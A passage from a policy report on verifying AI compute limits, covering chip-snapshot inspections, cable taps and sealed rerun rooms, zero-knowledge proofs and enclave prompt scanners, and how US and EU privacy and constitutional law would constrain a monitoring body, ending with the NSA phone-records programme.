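It would do so in a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The cluster would first check that the transcript matches the hashes the developer had already handed over. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the cluster would repeat only a few randomly chosen stretches. Starting from one saved copy of the weights, it would train for the next k steps on the recorded data and compare the result with the next saved copy:

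distance(recorded weights, repeated weights) < ε

Here ε is a small allowance for rounding differences between chips. The cluster could also run agreed checks on the transcript, such as adding up the compute or testing the finished model, and would release only the verdicts.

The number of inspections depends on the size of the run. Suppose the limit is 1.27 × 10^26 operations, and a company with 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model to twice that. Any snapshot from the second half of the run is incriminating. If the company spreads that half over a year to make it less conspicuous, it still needs about 4,030 chips at full speed, or 4 percent of its stock. With one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, 95 percent of those chips will have taken at least one in any 30-day period. A randomly chosen chip then has about a 3.8 percent chance of holding evidence:

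chance of missing the run = (1 − 0.038)^60 ≈ 10%

Sixty inspections a year would catch the company nine times out of ten. At the treaty drafts' limit of 10^24 operations, Shavit's formula gives about 7,600 inspections a year, or one chip in 13. Enforcing low limits this way therefore takes many inspections, as well as being intrusive. For runs of about 10^25 operations, Shavit estimated that some 230 inspectors could cover the world, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. His estimate assumed a world stock equal to 30 million H100s, about twice Epoch AI's count for January 2026.

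The main unsolved problem is that a developer might forge a transcript that leads to the right weights, and it may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the original run. Shavit suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know which weights the chips will log. This works less well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates some of its data during training. The chip's software also has to find the weights in memory and recognise when a job is not training. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

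The scheme also has a privacy drawback. Inspectors cannot tell from a single snapshot whether it came from a large run or a small one, so developers would have to keep transcripts even for small runs until the inspectors had finished with them. A hospital that adapted a model to patients' notes would have to store those notes for the inspection, although no inspector would read them. Shavit would like to exempt small clusters, which would spare most such developers.

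### What nuclear inspectors tried

Rival governments have tried something like the trusted cluster before. To confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, an inspector can measure its radiation, but the full measurement might reveal design secrets. Engineers therefore built information barriers, devices that take the measurement inside a closed system and show the inspector only a yes or no. One, CIVET, runs jointly written software on simple hardware that both sides can examine. Another, TRIS, uses custom hardware to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum.

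*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that in three decades, arms-control researchers failed to build a mutually trusted electronic system more complex than a very minimal chip. A saboteur can alter a chip's material during manufacture without adding a part or changing the layout, and even an electron microscope would probably not reveal the change.

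Information barriers for warhead inspections show that a one-word answer can satisfy an inspector when both sides have agreed on the question. But warhead inspectors ask the same simple question every time, while a check on an AI job may involve trillions of operations and rules that change every year. It seems unwise to plan on having a powerful AI chip that both Washington and Beijing would trust.

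### Devices that watch the connections

Baker and colleagues describe flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, as devices that both sides have vetted, placed where they can intercept the data passing between AI chips and compare it with what the operator has declared. Al Ramiah and colleagues' sealed box with a supervising processor is similar. Engineers could add simpler versions to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware around each chip. Some designs could also block a forbidden job. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any such action, since whoever controls the device could otherwise switch off another country's computers.

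In a June 2026 working paper, Cankaya, of the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a design meant to work without a shared chip. Each side uses its own computers and checks the other's output. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, such as splitters that copy a light signal from one glass fibre into two. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the design, calls it the "Glass Perimeter" for this reason.

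For a chatbot service, it would work like this:

1. A user's prompt enters a group of AI servers, and the answer comes out. A tap on the cable receives a copy of all the traffic.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in fixed slices. Its circuits can do nothing else, and they don't recognise where one message ends and the next begins.
3. The hashes go to the monitoring body through equipment belonging to the operator, which removes any signal hidden in the timing or the light. The operator calculates the same hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving.
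4. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it, and writes a list of what each slice contains.
5. Later, the monitoring body picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link.
6. The operator puts the matching traffic and the model's weights into a sealed room in the same data center. The room holds at least three small clusters, of which the operator trusts one, the monitoring body another and a third party the last.
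7. Each cluster reruns the job and checks it against the rules. If the clusters agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both sides see it.

An earlier paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), describes the tap. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, but those taps aren't built to withstand a hostile state.

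Rerunning a job is useful only if it gives the same answer, and tiny rounding differences can change a model's output. Cankaya argues that other hardware can reproduce the result exactly if the operator records the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests each chip processed together. He has demonstrated this on a small model. If this also works for large models, it would remove the need for Shavit's rounding allowance, at least for inference.

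### How many conversations enter the room

If a share p of requests breaks the rules, the chance that n random checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 3,000 checks and a violation rate of 0.1 percent, the chance of catching at least one violation is 95 percent, regardless of the data center's size. In Cankaya's example, a group of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, so 3,000 checks a day would bring one request in 5.7 million into the sealed room. An operator that broke the rules in 0.1 percent of its requests every day would have a 5 percent chance of going undetected for one day and a 0.25 percent chance of going undetected for two.

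Confidential data would stay in the building, as Cankaya promises, but some of it would enter a computer that the monitoring body controls. Cankaya admits that a leak of even a few bits from this room could matter. The body could, for example, program its computer to produce results that don't match the others', and each false mismatch would send the body one bit. Both sides would have to agree on how many mismatches to tolerate before someone investigates.

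The operator's store of traffic is a greater privacy risk than the sample. To answer any challenge, the operator has to keep every conversation or be able to reproduce it, including those users have asked it to delete. Someone could steal this archive, and a court might order the operator to open it. Cankaya wants the monitoring body to be able to re-examine old records with better software, which favours keeping them for a long time. Keeping them for only a few days would be safer, and 3,000 checks a day would still catch a steady violator.

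The sealed room can also run any screening program that the two sides agree on, including an AI model that reads conversations for forbidden uses. Cankaya includes this for agreements that ban uses such as covert influence campaigns. A body that monitors only hardware and workloads doesn't need it. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a narrower test that doesn't depend on what the conversation is about. It measures how well a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts each output. Better predictions leave less room to smuggle out the results of a hidden job.

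Nobody has yet built the whole system. Training is harder to check than inference because the chips exchange far more data and the taps may have to surround an entire cluster. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), serious effort could make data centers verifiable within a few years, using purpose-built devices and a data center that both sides have checked. Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around the technical methods until research advances substantially.

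Regulators can start sooner with companies that cooperate. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), the nonprofit OpenMined has built software that lets outside researchers query an AI system without seeing the sensitive data behind it, and has used the software with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed).

### Proofs instead of a sealed room

A zero-knowledge proof would keep content away from the monitoring body's computers altogether. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. For an AI job, the statement has this form:

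I know a secret w such that C(x, w) = y

C is the model's calculation, x is the public input, y is the public output, and w is whatever the operator wants to hide, such as the weights. The monitoring body checks the proof mathematically, so it doesn't have to trust a chip vendor. It still needs the taps' hashes, because without them an operator could prove facts about only its compliant jobs.

Proofs are slow to generate. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At 40 percent utilisation, the same chip could run the pass in just under half a second, so the proof took nearly 2,000 times as long. Proving all 17 billion daily requests in Cankaya's example would take about 160 million chips.

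Proving a sample is much more realistic. One chip can produce about 108 of these proofs a day, so 28 chips could produce 3,000. A model 100 times larger would need about 280 chips, or 0.14 percent of the 200,000, if proving time keeps growing as slowly as it did in zkLLM's tests, but nobody has shown that it does at that size. These proof systems also usually reveal the model's architecture, and they use whole numbers, which don't exactly reproduce the rounding on AI chips. *Beyond Training* puts practical use five to ten years away.

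### Scanning prompts inside an enclave

All these methods can work without examining what users' messages mean. The hardest case is software that reads every prompt inside an enclave and reports only violations. Gloria Z argues that such software could reconcile safety with privacy. Under this proposal, the law would require every prompt to pass through a safety filter, the chip would attest that the filter was running, and an auditor would check the filter's code instead of the conversations. Officials would have no reason to collect chat logs, and the same audit could show that a government was not misusing the system.

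*Auditor in a box* describes a prototype in which an AI company and a customer sign a plan that states what the monitoring may look for and disclose. The company encrypts the customer's conversations with a key that only a secure enclave can use, so it can't read the conversations it stores. An open-source language model in the enclave answers the questions that the plan allows and rejects the others. A simple program can limit each answer to a single bit. A customer who thinks a flag is mistaken can submit more evidence, for example that a suspicious name belongs to one of its products, and the enclave checks again.

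In the worked example, the company learns only what share of a user's chats are about work. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes the same kind of scheme, in which any change of scope needs new signatures from both sides. The prototype is not secure. Anyone can sign in as either party, and no determined opponent has tested it. Because the model is public, a customer could also test wording on a private copy until some of it fooled the classifier. Choosing at random among several models would make this harder.

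Critics object that "privacy-preserving" monitoring could easily become ordinary monitoring. Once every prompt passes through a scanner, they argue, a government could search for something else just by changing the scanner's instructions. They point to online child protection, where they believe that agencies eager to spy have overwhelmed the people who wanted to protect privacy. *Auditor in a box* concedes the technical point that the same classifier could look for bioweapons or for political affiliation if given a different description.

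Supporters can answer that attestation would expose the change. A new instruction alters either the measurement or the signed plan, so a government could not secretly widen the search, as it could with a scanner on an ordinary server. This is a real advantage, but people who can see a change cannot always stop it. In the prototype, the customer can refuse to sign. Under a national scheme, the government and the company would probably sign, and the hundreds of millions of people whose messages the scanner reads would have no say.

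Limiting a scanner's output protects users less than it seems to, because a single bit can reveal whether someone supports an opposition party. Leaving names out of reports protects users but gives investigators little to act on. If a report names an account, it exposes that person even when the scanner is wrong. At 17 billion requests a day, a scanner that wrongly flagged one harmless request in a million would produce 17,000 false reports daily.

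Gloria Z shows that a machine can check prompts without giving officials the conversations to read, but not that the list of violations would stay short. The critics are making a prediction about politics, and one example from another field can't establish how likely it is. Their prediction also doesn't count against enclaves that only identify the model and the size of a job, since those contain no scanner for a later government to redirect. A compute-monitoring law could allow that kind of attestation and forbid the monitoring body from running or requiring a prompt scanner, even one that reports a single bit.

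## What constitutional and privacy law allows

A legislature can permit attestation and forbid prompt scanning, but the courts may strike down other parts of a compute-monitoring law. It would probably be lawful for a US monitoring body to order a compute provider to report how many chip-hours a customer used. Courts might reject an order to report whether the customer's model is dangerous, on the grounds that it forces the provider to speak. An order to decrypt the customer's training data would almost certainly require a warrant. European law protects people from the collection of metadata about them more than US law does.

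*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, examines US law in detail. Courts have rarely addressed compute monitoring, so Lu reasons from cases about telephones, email and child abuse images.

### When a provider's search counts as the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. In a criminal investigation, officials usually need a warrant, which a judge may issue only if there is probable cause to expect evidence in the place they want to search. Companies can search their own systems without a warrant, but a company that searches mainly to help the government becomes its agent, and the Fourth Amendment then applies to its searches too.

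Most of the relevant cases concern child sexual abuse images. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know about them. It does not require platforms to search for them, but many do, by comparing hashes of users' files with hashes of known images. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Google was not a government agent because no statute compelled it to match hashes. The Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had an independent business purpose for searching.

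An order to inspect training data would be harder to defend. In the Sixth Circuit, a company becomes a government agent if the government compels it to search. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, asks whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or itself. Lu finds no public sign that the large cloud companies examine what their customers train, so a provider that began looking only after Congress told it to could hardly claim a business reason for the search.

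Lu thinks the rule Commerce proposed in 2024 would not have made providers government agents, because it covered only training runs they knew about. But that would have depended on how Commerce enforced the rule. If Commerce had penalised providers for failing to notice a dangerous model, they would have had to look for one, and a court could reasonably have called this compulsion.

Officials can also violate the Fourth Amendment by looking further than the company did. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one image attached to an email, and an analyst at the National Center opened the email and its other attachments. The Tenth Circuit held that this was a new search. The Ninth Circuit reached the same conclusion in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), where officials opened files that Google's software had flagged but no employee had viewed. The Fifth and Sixth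 Circuits disagree. In *Miller*, the Sixth Circuit relied on a finding that Google's matching was so reliable that officials learned nothing new by opening the files.

Even the Sixth Circuit's reasoning would not help an official who opened a job because a classifier had flagged it as hidden training. A hash match is almost certainly correct, but in the earlier example of 1,000 jobs, only 10 of the 40 flags were correct. So the official would learn much from opening the job that the provider had not known.

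Congress probably could not free a monitoring body from the Fourth Amendment by setting it up as a private nonprofit. The National Center is one, but the court in *Ackerman* treated it as part of the government because of the powers and duties federal law gave it.

### Chip-hours as business records

Under the Constitution, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court decided that people generally have no such expectation about information they voluntarily give to a business, a rule known as the third-party doctrine. *United States v. Miller* (1976) concerned a customer's cheques and deposit slips at a bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a phone company recorded the numbers that a robbery suspect dialled from home and gave them to the police, who had no warrant. The Court distinguished the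 numbers from the conversations.

Lower courts have since applied the doctrine to IP addresses and to the sender and recipient lines of emails. Lu concludes by analogy that the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect records of compute purchases and use. This seems right for a company's chip-hours, because a customer has to tell the provider how many chips it wants to rent, and the provider needs that number to bill the customer.

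The provider may still object on its own behalf. In 1974, the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring banks to report large cash transactions, and those rules are a model for several compute proposals. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels could not get a neutral official to review the demand before they faced a penalty for refusing. A monthly report whose contents are fixed by statute resembles the bank reports, while surprise demands for a provider's logs look more like the hotel inspections.

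The third-party doctrine doesn't help a monitoring body that takes its own readings, because nobody has volunteered them. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that police had searched a house by pointing a thermal imager at it, even though the device measured only heat from the outside. In 2018, the Seventh Circuit held that a city had searched its residents' homes by recording their electricity use every 15 minutes. The court allowed this because the city was running a power grid, not investigating crimes, but warned that shorter intervals or easy police access might change the result.

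Courts give business premises, such as data centers, less protection than homes. Even so, a law requiring a power meter that takes two readings a second would be easier to defend if it kept the readings from police and prosecutors.

### Encrypted content

In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), investigators obtained about 27,000 of a businessman's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. The Sixth Circuit held that he had a reasonable expectation of privacy in their contents, even though the provider had a contractual right to access them. The Supreme Court has moved in the same direction, requiring a warrant to search the phone of someone under arrest in *Riley v. California* (2014). In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it refused to apply the third-party doctrine to a week of phone location records. Those records revealed far more than a list of dialled numbers, and a phone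 user could hardly avoid producing them.

Lu argues that data in the cloud deserve similar protection because training data often include sensitive records. A customer who encrypts the data and keeps the key, or rents a machine with a trusted execution environment, has also made a deliberate effort to exclude others. One lower court has compared encrypted files to items in an opaque container, which the police generally cannot open without a warrant.

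By contrast, the legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create an expectation of privacy. He compared it to writing in code or a foreign language, and said the Fourth Amendment has never stopped police from translating a letter. Critics reply that anyone with enough knowledge can translate a language, but nobody can guess a modern encryption key.

Kerr's argument concerns encrypted text that the government already has lawfully. It gives officials no right to take a customer's files from a data center or to demand the key, so it matters less here than it may first appear. The customer in *Warshak* did not need encryption to win. But if Kerr is right, inspectors who could lawfully copy encrypted traffic might also be free to break the encryption years later. A monitoring body that must not access content should therefore refuse encrypted copies too.

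People can give up their Fourth Amendment protection by consenting to a search, but courts disagree about whether accepting a company's terms of service counts as consent. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a California court held that a man had consented to Microsoft's search of his online folders by accepting terms that allowed it. In *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014), a New York court found consent where the terms clearly warned that the company would actively help the police, but not where they only mentioned law enforcement in passing. Kerr thinks terms of service should be irrelevant to consent.

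According to Lu, the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google leave customers in control of their data and include no warning that the company will monitor content for the police. The terms are therefore poor evidence that customers consent to such monitoring. Congress could order providers to add a warning, but customers would have no real choice if every large provider's contract contained it. And a patient whose records are in a hospital's training data has usually never seen the cloud company's terms.

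### The geofence ruling of 2026

After Lu's note appeared, the US Supreme Court again narrowed the third-party doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a bank robbery had used a "geofence" warrant to make Google search its location records for every phone within 150 metres of the building. Google gave them location data for 19 users without names, then further data for nine of them, and finally the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

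The government argued that police had not conducted a search, because they had looked at only two hours of data and Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location feature. The Court rejected both arguments. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". The majority also thought that users reasonably regard the emails, documents and photographs they keep on Google's servers as their own.

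Justice Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but would have relied on the Fourth Amendment's protection of people's "papers" and "effects". He asked whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial". The majority distinguished the two 1970s cases but did not overrule them. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the geofence warrant was valid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the decision casts serious doubt on applying the doctrine to digital information.

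*Chatrie* probably makes little difference to the legal protection of corporate chip-hour records. A bill for 35 million chip-hours does not reveal anyone's doctor or religion, so it is more like a bank record than a record of someone's movements.

The ruling matters more for records about individual users. Lu's claim that "usage logs" fall outside the Fourth Amendment now looks too broad. Ordinary phone use adds to a chatbot company's log of request times and lengths, and the log can reveal people's habits. The government might now need a warrant for even two hours of entries. A law that lets officials collect "usage data" could therefore be constitutional when they ask for a company's monthly total but unconstitutional when they ask for a log of each person's requests.

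### The line in the Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 treats content and records differently. It covers companies that offer electronic communications, remote storage or computer processing to the public, so it should apply to most companies that rent out AI chips. It probably doesn't cover a developer's private cluster.

Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that prompts and answers count as the contents of communications under the Act, even though a computer is on the other end. For more than 20 years, courts have treated a person's exchanges with a website as communications, and have counted search queries as contents. Federal agents seem to agree. They cited the Act when they sought a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, and the FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's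 chatbot. Pfefferkorn concedes that an agent may have copied the wording of the ChatGPT warrant application from a template for email cases.

The Stored Communications Act still allows officials to get some stored content with a subpoena, which needs no probable cause, if they notify the customer. Since *Warshak*, however, technology companies have generally insisted on a warrant. OpenAI's policy requires "a valid warrant or equivalent", but xAI's also mentions subpoenas and court orders. A compute-monitoring law should include the warrant requirement, because companies can change their policies at any time.

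The Act lets officials use a subpoena to get a customer's name, address, connection times, IP addresses and means of payment. Most other non-content records require a court order based on specific facts showing that they are relevant to a criminal investigation. Neither procedure suits a monthly report of chip-hours used by customers whom nobody suspects of a crime. The Act also bars providers from volunteering these figures to a government body, except in cases such as an emergency or with the customer's consent. Congress would therefore have to authorise regular reports explicitly.

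The Act's definition of contents helps with difficult cases because it includes any "information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, whatever the data field is called. A log of which experts a model used for each token should meet that definition, since Nuriyev and Kulp recovered most of the text from such a log. A building's power reading would not meet it. The length and timing of messages are harder to classify because observers can only sometimes use them to guess the topic.

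### Reporting facts and judging models

The First Amendment protects the freedom not to speak, so a company can challenge a reporting requirement as compelled speech. Under the test in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and isn't unduly burdensome.

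Lu expects reports of names, payment details, chip-hours and the dates of training runs to pass this test easily. Providers already keep most of these facts for their own use. A report on whether a model could help someone commit cyberattacks would be a greater burden. The provider would have to judge the model's purpose, its abilities and which uses count as malicious, often without being able to see the model, and it might have to build new inspection tools.

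Recent rulings strengthen Lu's point about judgements but make the point about facts less certain. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) reports that some courts now read *Zauderer* narrowly. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online companies report on the risks their products posed to children, because the law required them to give opinions about harmful content. California had promised to keep those reports confidential, so confidentiality alone may not make a compute reporting requirement constitutional.

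California is also defending its AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI challenged it, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. But he did not apply *Zauderer*. He used the stricter *Central Hudson* test, which asks whether a rule directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse his decision on 18 November, and the court had not published a ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

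If other courts follow Bernal, collecting less data will both protect privacy and help a compute-monitoring law survive a court challenge. The government would struggle to defend an order for per-second readings from every chip if a monthly total would serve the same purpose.

A Ninth Circuit ruling on climate disclosure suggests a similar boundary. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, California may require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but the court has temporarily blocked it from requiring reports of indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. The permitted figures are quantities, like chip-hours, whereas reporting financial risk is more like describing a model's dangers. The parallel is imperfect because indirect emissions are also quantities, though companies have to estimate many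 of them.

Developers may also object that a report would reveal trade secrets. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes xAI's claim that the law violates the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it promised to protect. Chip-hour figures have some commercial value, but far less than model weights.

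*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) suggests limiting monitoring software on chips to a small set of critical information and excluding training data, but allowing it to collect snapshots of the weights. Collecting the snapshots is hard to accept because it would give the government a copy of the model. Keeping only a hash of each snapshot on the chip, as Shavit proposed, would avoid this.

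### Forcing a provider to break its encryption

In 2016, a federal judge ordered Apple to write software that would bypass the security features of an iPhone used by a gunman in San Bernardino, California. Apple objected, arguing among other things that this would be compelled speech. The FBI then got into the phone another way, and the courts never settled the question. Bernabei and colleagues expect the episode to make companies wary of monitoring systems on chips, even systems that don't reveal private information.

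Lu argues that an order to build a decryption tool for cloud data would probably violate the First Amendment. The argument has four steps:

1. Computer code can be speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers encryption source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The Ninth Circuit had reached a similar conclusion in *Bernstein* (1999), an opinion it later withdrew.
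2. A cloud company's encryption expresses its views on privacy, which it also states publicly to customers.
3. A company forced to build a back door has to convey the opposite message.
4. Such an order must therefore pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, and a back door into every customer's data would be too broad to pass it.

The second step is the weakest. The programmers in *Junger* and *Bernstein* wanted to publish code for other people to read, whereas a decryption tool runs inside a data center and customers never see it. Courts distinguish expressive code from functional code, and several commentators consider this kind of encryption software functional. Lu replies that code can be both, and that the provider's public promises give its encryption a meaning. But a company could say the same about almost any product. A car maker that advertises speed doesn't have a free-speech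 right to refuse to install a speed limiter that a regulator requires, even if it objects to the message.

Since 1994, federal law has required US phone companies to design their networks so that police with a court order can tap calls. The law does not require the companies to endorse wiretapping, and a court could treat a decryption tool the same way.

The free-speech claim would be stronger if the government forced a provider to say something false. Suppose a provider had to build a back door into a trusted execution environment while still signing statements that nobody could read the data. People rely on those statements as assertions of fact, so the order would compel a lie. A ban on telling customers about the back door would also restrict speech directly. But an order to weaken the encryption openly would raise neither problem, and a provider that challenged it on First Amendment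 grounds alone could well lose.

Lu's practical objections are stronger. A back door for every customer would expose a huge amount of innocent data to find a few dangerous projects, and someone training a dangerous model could get around it by adding a separate layer of encryption. These points would also help customers who challenged the searches under the Fourth Amendment, since they wouldn't have to prove that code is speech.

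### The three orders under US law

An order to report chip-hours is the most likely to survive a court challenge, because the figure comes from a business record about a company and the report is factual. Congress would have to authorise the order because of the Stored Communications Act. Congress should define the customer as the organisation that rents the chips, so that a later official could not use the same power to ask for records of individual chatbot users.

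If the government ordered a compute provider to report whether a model is dangerous, the provider might have to search its customer's content for the government and would have to state an opinion it may not hold. Congress could avoid both problems by having the provider report only the size of the run and sending the developer's model to an outside tester. It could also order the developer to hand over any test results it already has. Those results would contain judgements about danger, but the developer would be disclosing an existing document, not forming a new opinion for the government.

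An order to decrypt a customer's training data is a search of content. The monitoring body will probably need a warrant based on evidence about that customer, and a flag from a classifier that is right a quarter of the time might not be enough. Even with a warrant, a provider can hand over only what it can read. If the customer has the only key, officials will have to go to the customer, which at least gives the customer a chance to object. A company cannot refuse because its own records would incriminate it, since the Supreme Court has long held that only individuals have that privilege. The government can therefore investigate a suspected developer without making every cloud company build a back door.

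### Why Europe protects metadata more

European law has no equivalent of the third-party doctrine. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and personal data, and people keep that protection when they give their data to a company.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, applied the Charter to metadata in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). An EU law had required phone and internet companies to keep records for between six months and two years of who contacted whom, when and from where. The law excluded the content of messages, but the Court still struck it down because the records as a whole could allow very precise conclusions about people's private lives. The law covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to serious crime, and did not adequately limit official access.

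In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), a case about Swedish and British laws, the EU Court of Justice held that EU countries may not order the general retention of everyone's traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime. Countries may order targeted retention, but police normally need approval from a court or an independent body before they see the data. In the US, the government relied on *Smith v. Maryland* to defend its bulk collection of phone records.

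*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) added an exception for governments facing a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. They may order companies to keep everyone's traffic data for a limited time, subject to independent review. Supporters of compute monitoring would probably invoke this exception, since they often describe advanced AI as a security threat. But they would have to show that the threat justified keeping data about ordinary users, which is much harder than justifying a register of large clusters.

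In a second *La Quadrature du Net* case in 2024, the Court let a French agency pursue online copyright infringement by matching internet addresses to names. One condition was that internet companies keep the addresses strictly separate from other records, so that nobody could combine them into a detailed picture of a person's life. The design of a database can therefore affect whether official access to it is lawful. A monitoring body in Europe could argue that technical separation makes its work more proportionate, and critics could object if that separation were missing.

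The retention cases mainly concern communications companies, and a company that rents out chips usually isn't one. However, the Charter binds EU lawmakers in any field, and in 2022 the Court used similar reasoning to limit the use of airline passengers' records. That ruling also forbade self-learning systems that change their criteria for flagging passengers without human review. If the Court applied the same rule to a classifier that flags people's AI use, the monitoring body could not let the classifier retrain itself without human review.

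The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds detailed rules on personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable living person. An organisation must collect such data for a specific, stated purpose and generally may not reuse them for an incompatible one. It may collect only what that purpose requires (the minimisation rule) and must not keep the data in identifiable form longer than necessary. A provider checking customers' identities could justify recording the names of a company's owners, but it would struggle to justify sending their home addresses to a monitoring body that needs only the company number. EU institutions, including the Commission's AI Office, follow a separate regulation with very similar rules.

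| Information | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A company's monthly chip-hours | Probably no search | Usually not personal data |
| Home addresses of a customer's owners | Probably no search | Personal data, for a stated purpose and only if needed |
| A chatbot user's IP address | Generally no search under existing rulings | Personal data if the holder has the means to identify the user |
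| Time and length of every user's requests | Possibly a search since *Chatrie* | Personal data, with blanket retention hard to justify |
| Prompts and outputs | Warrant normally needed | Strict limits, and no general access for officials |

The last row rests partly on *Schrems* (2015), in which the Court of Justice held that laws giving public authorities general access to the content of communications violate the essence of the right to private life. The Court does not weigh such a violation against its benefits. It is unclear whether the Court would consider it general access if a scanner read every prompt inside an enclave and reported one bit.

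European law also has gaps. The GDPR does not cover national security, and lawmakers can permit new uses of personal data if these are necessary and proportionate. The GDPR also does little to protect companies, so a developer worried about revealing its training schedule would have to rely mainly on rules about business secrets. In a 2020 tax case from Luxembourg, however, the Court held that a company ordered to hand over information must be able to challenge the order before a judge.

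These rules would also affect an international monitoring body. In 2017, the Court ruled that the EU could not sign a draft agreement to send airline passengers' records to Canada, because the draft did not sufficiently limit how Canada could use, retain and pass on the records. The treaty body that Scher and colleagues propose would withhold nothing from the United States or China. The EU could probably give the body its own chip counts, but sending records about identifiable users or researchers on those terms would almost certainly be unlawful.

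## Designing the body and its legal limits

Constitutional law would stop a US monitoring body from reading most prompts without a warrant, but it leaves the rest of the design to the legislature. A founding statute, or a treaty for an international body, has to specify who stores the raw readings, how soon the holder must delete them, and whether an immigration agency may see them. The closest precedent is the US government's bulk collection of phone records, which officials also defended by saying that it covered only metadata.

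### The phone-records programme

In late 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The records listed the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. From May 2006, the programme ran under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, renewed it about every 90 days. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents to journalists.

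On paper the limits were strict, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes. Analysts could search only for numbers that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism, and the NSA had to delete records after five years. But each search reached a long way. Analysts could see the suspect's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further. If everyone has 75 new contacts, the last step alone reaches:

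75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 phone numbers

From 2012, the NSA could put the results of all approved searches in a separate database, the "corporate store". The board estimated that if the NSA searched about 300 suspect numbers a year, the store would cover more than 120 million phone numbers. Analysts could search it without suspecting anyone in particular. Search results were exempt from the five-year deletion rule, and the court's orders did not require a log of who looked at them. The original limits still applied to the main database, but analysts could avoid them by using the copied results. A compute-monitoring law should therefore apply every limit to copies and search results too.

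The NSA also broke the rules from the start. Until early 2009, a program checked each day's incoming phone records against a list of numbers that interested analysts. By then the list had nearly 18,000 numbers, and officials had approved fewer than 2,000. The NSA told the court it had thought the rules covered only "archived" records, not new ones on their way into the database. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity". The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, admitted that no single person had fully understood the system's technical design. In April 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records without knowing it. The NSA gave them more training and changed its software, but two analysts later searched for 280 foreign numbers without the required check.

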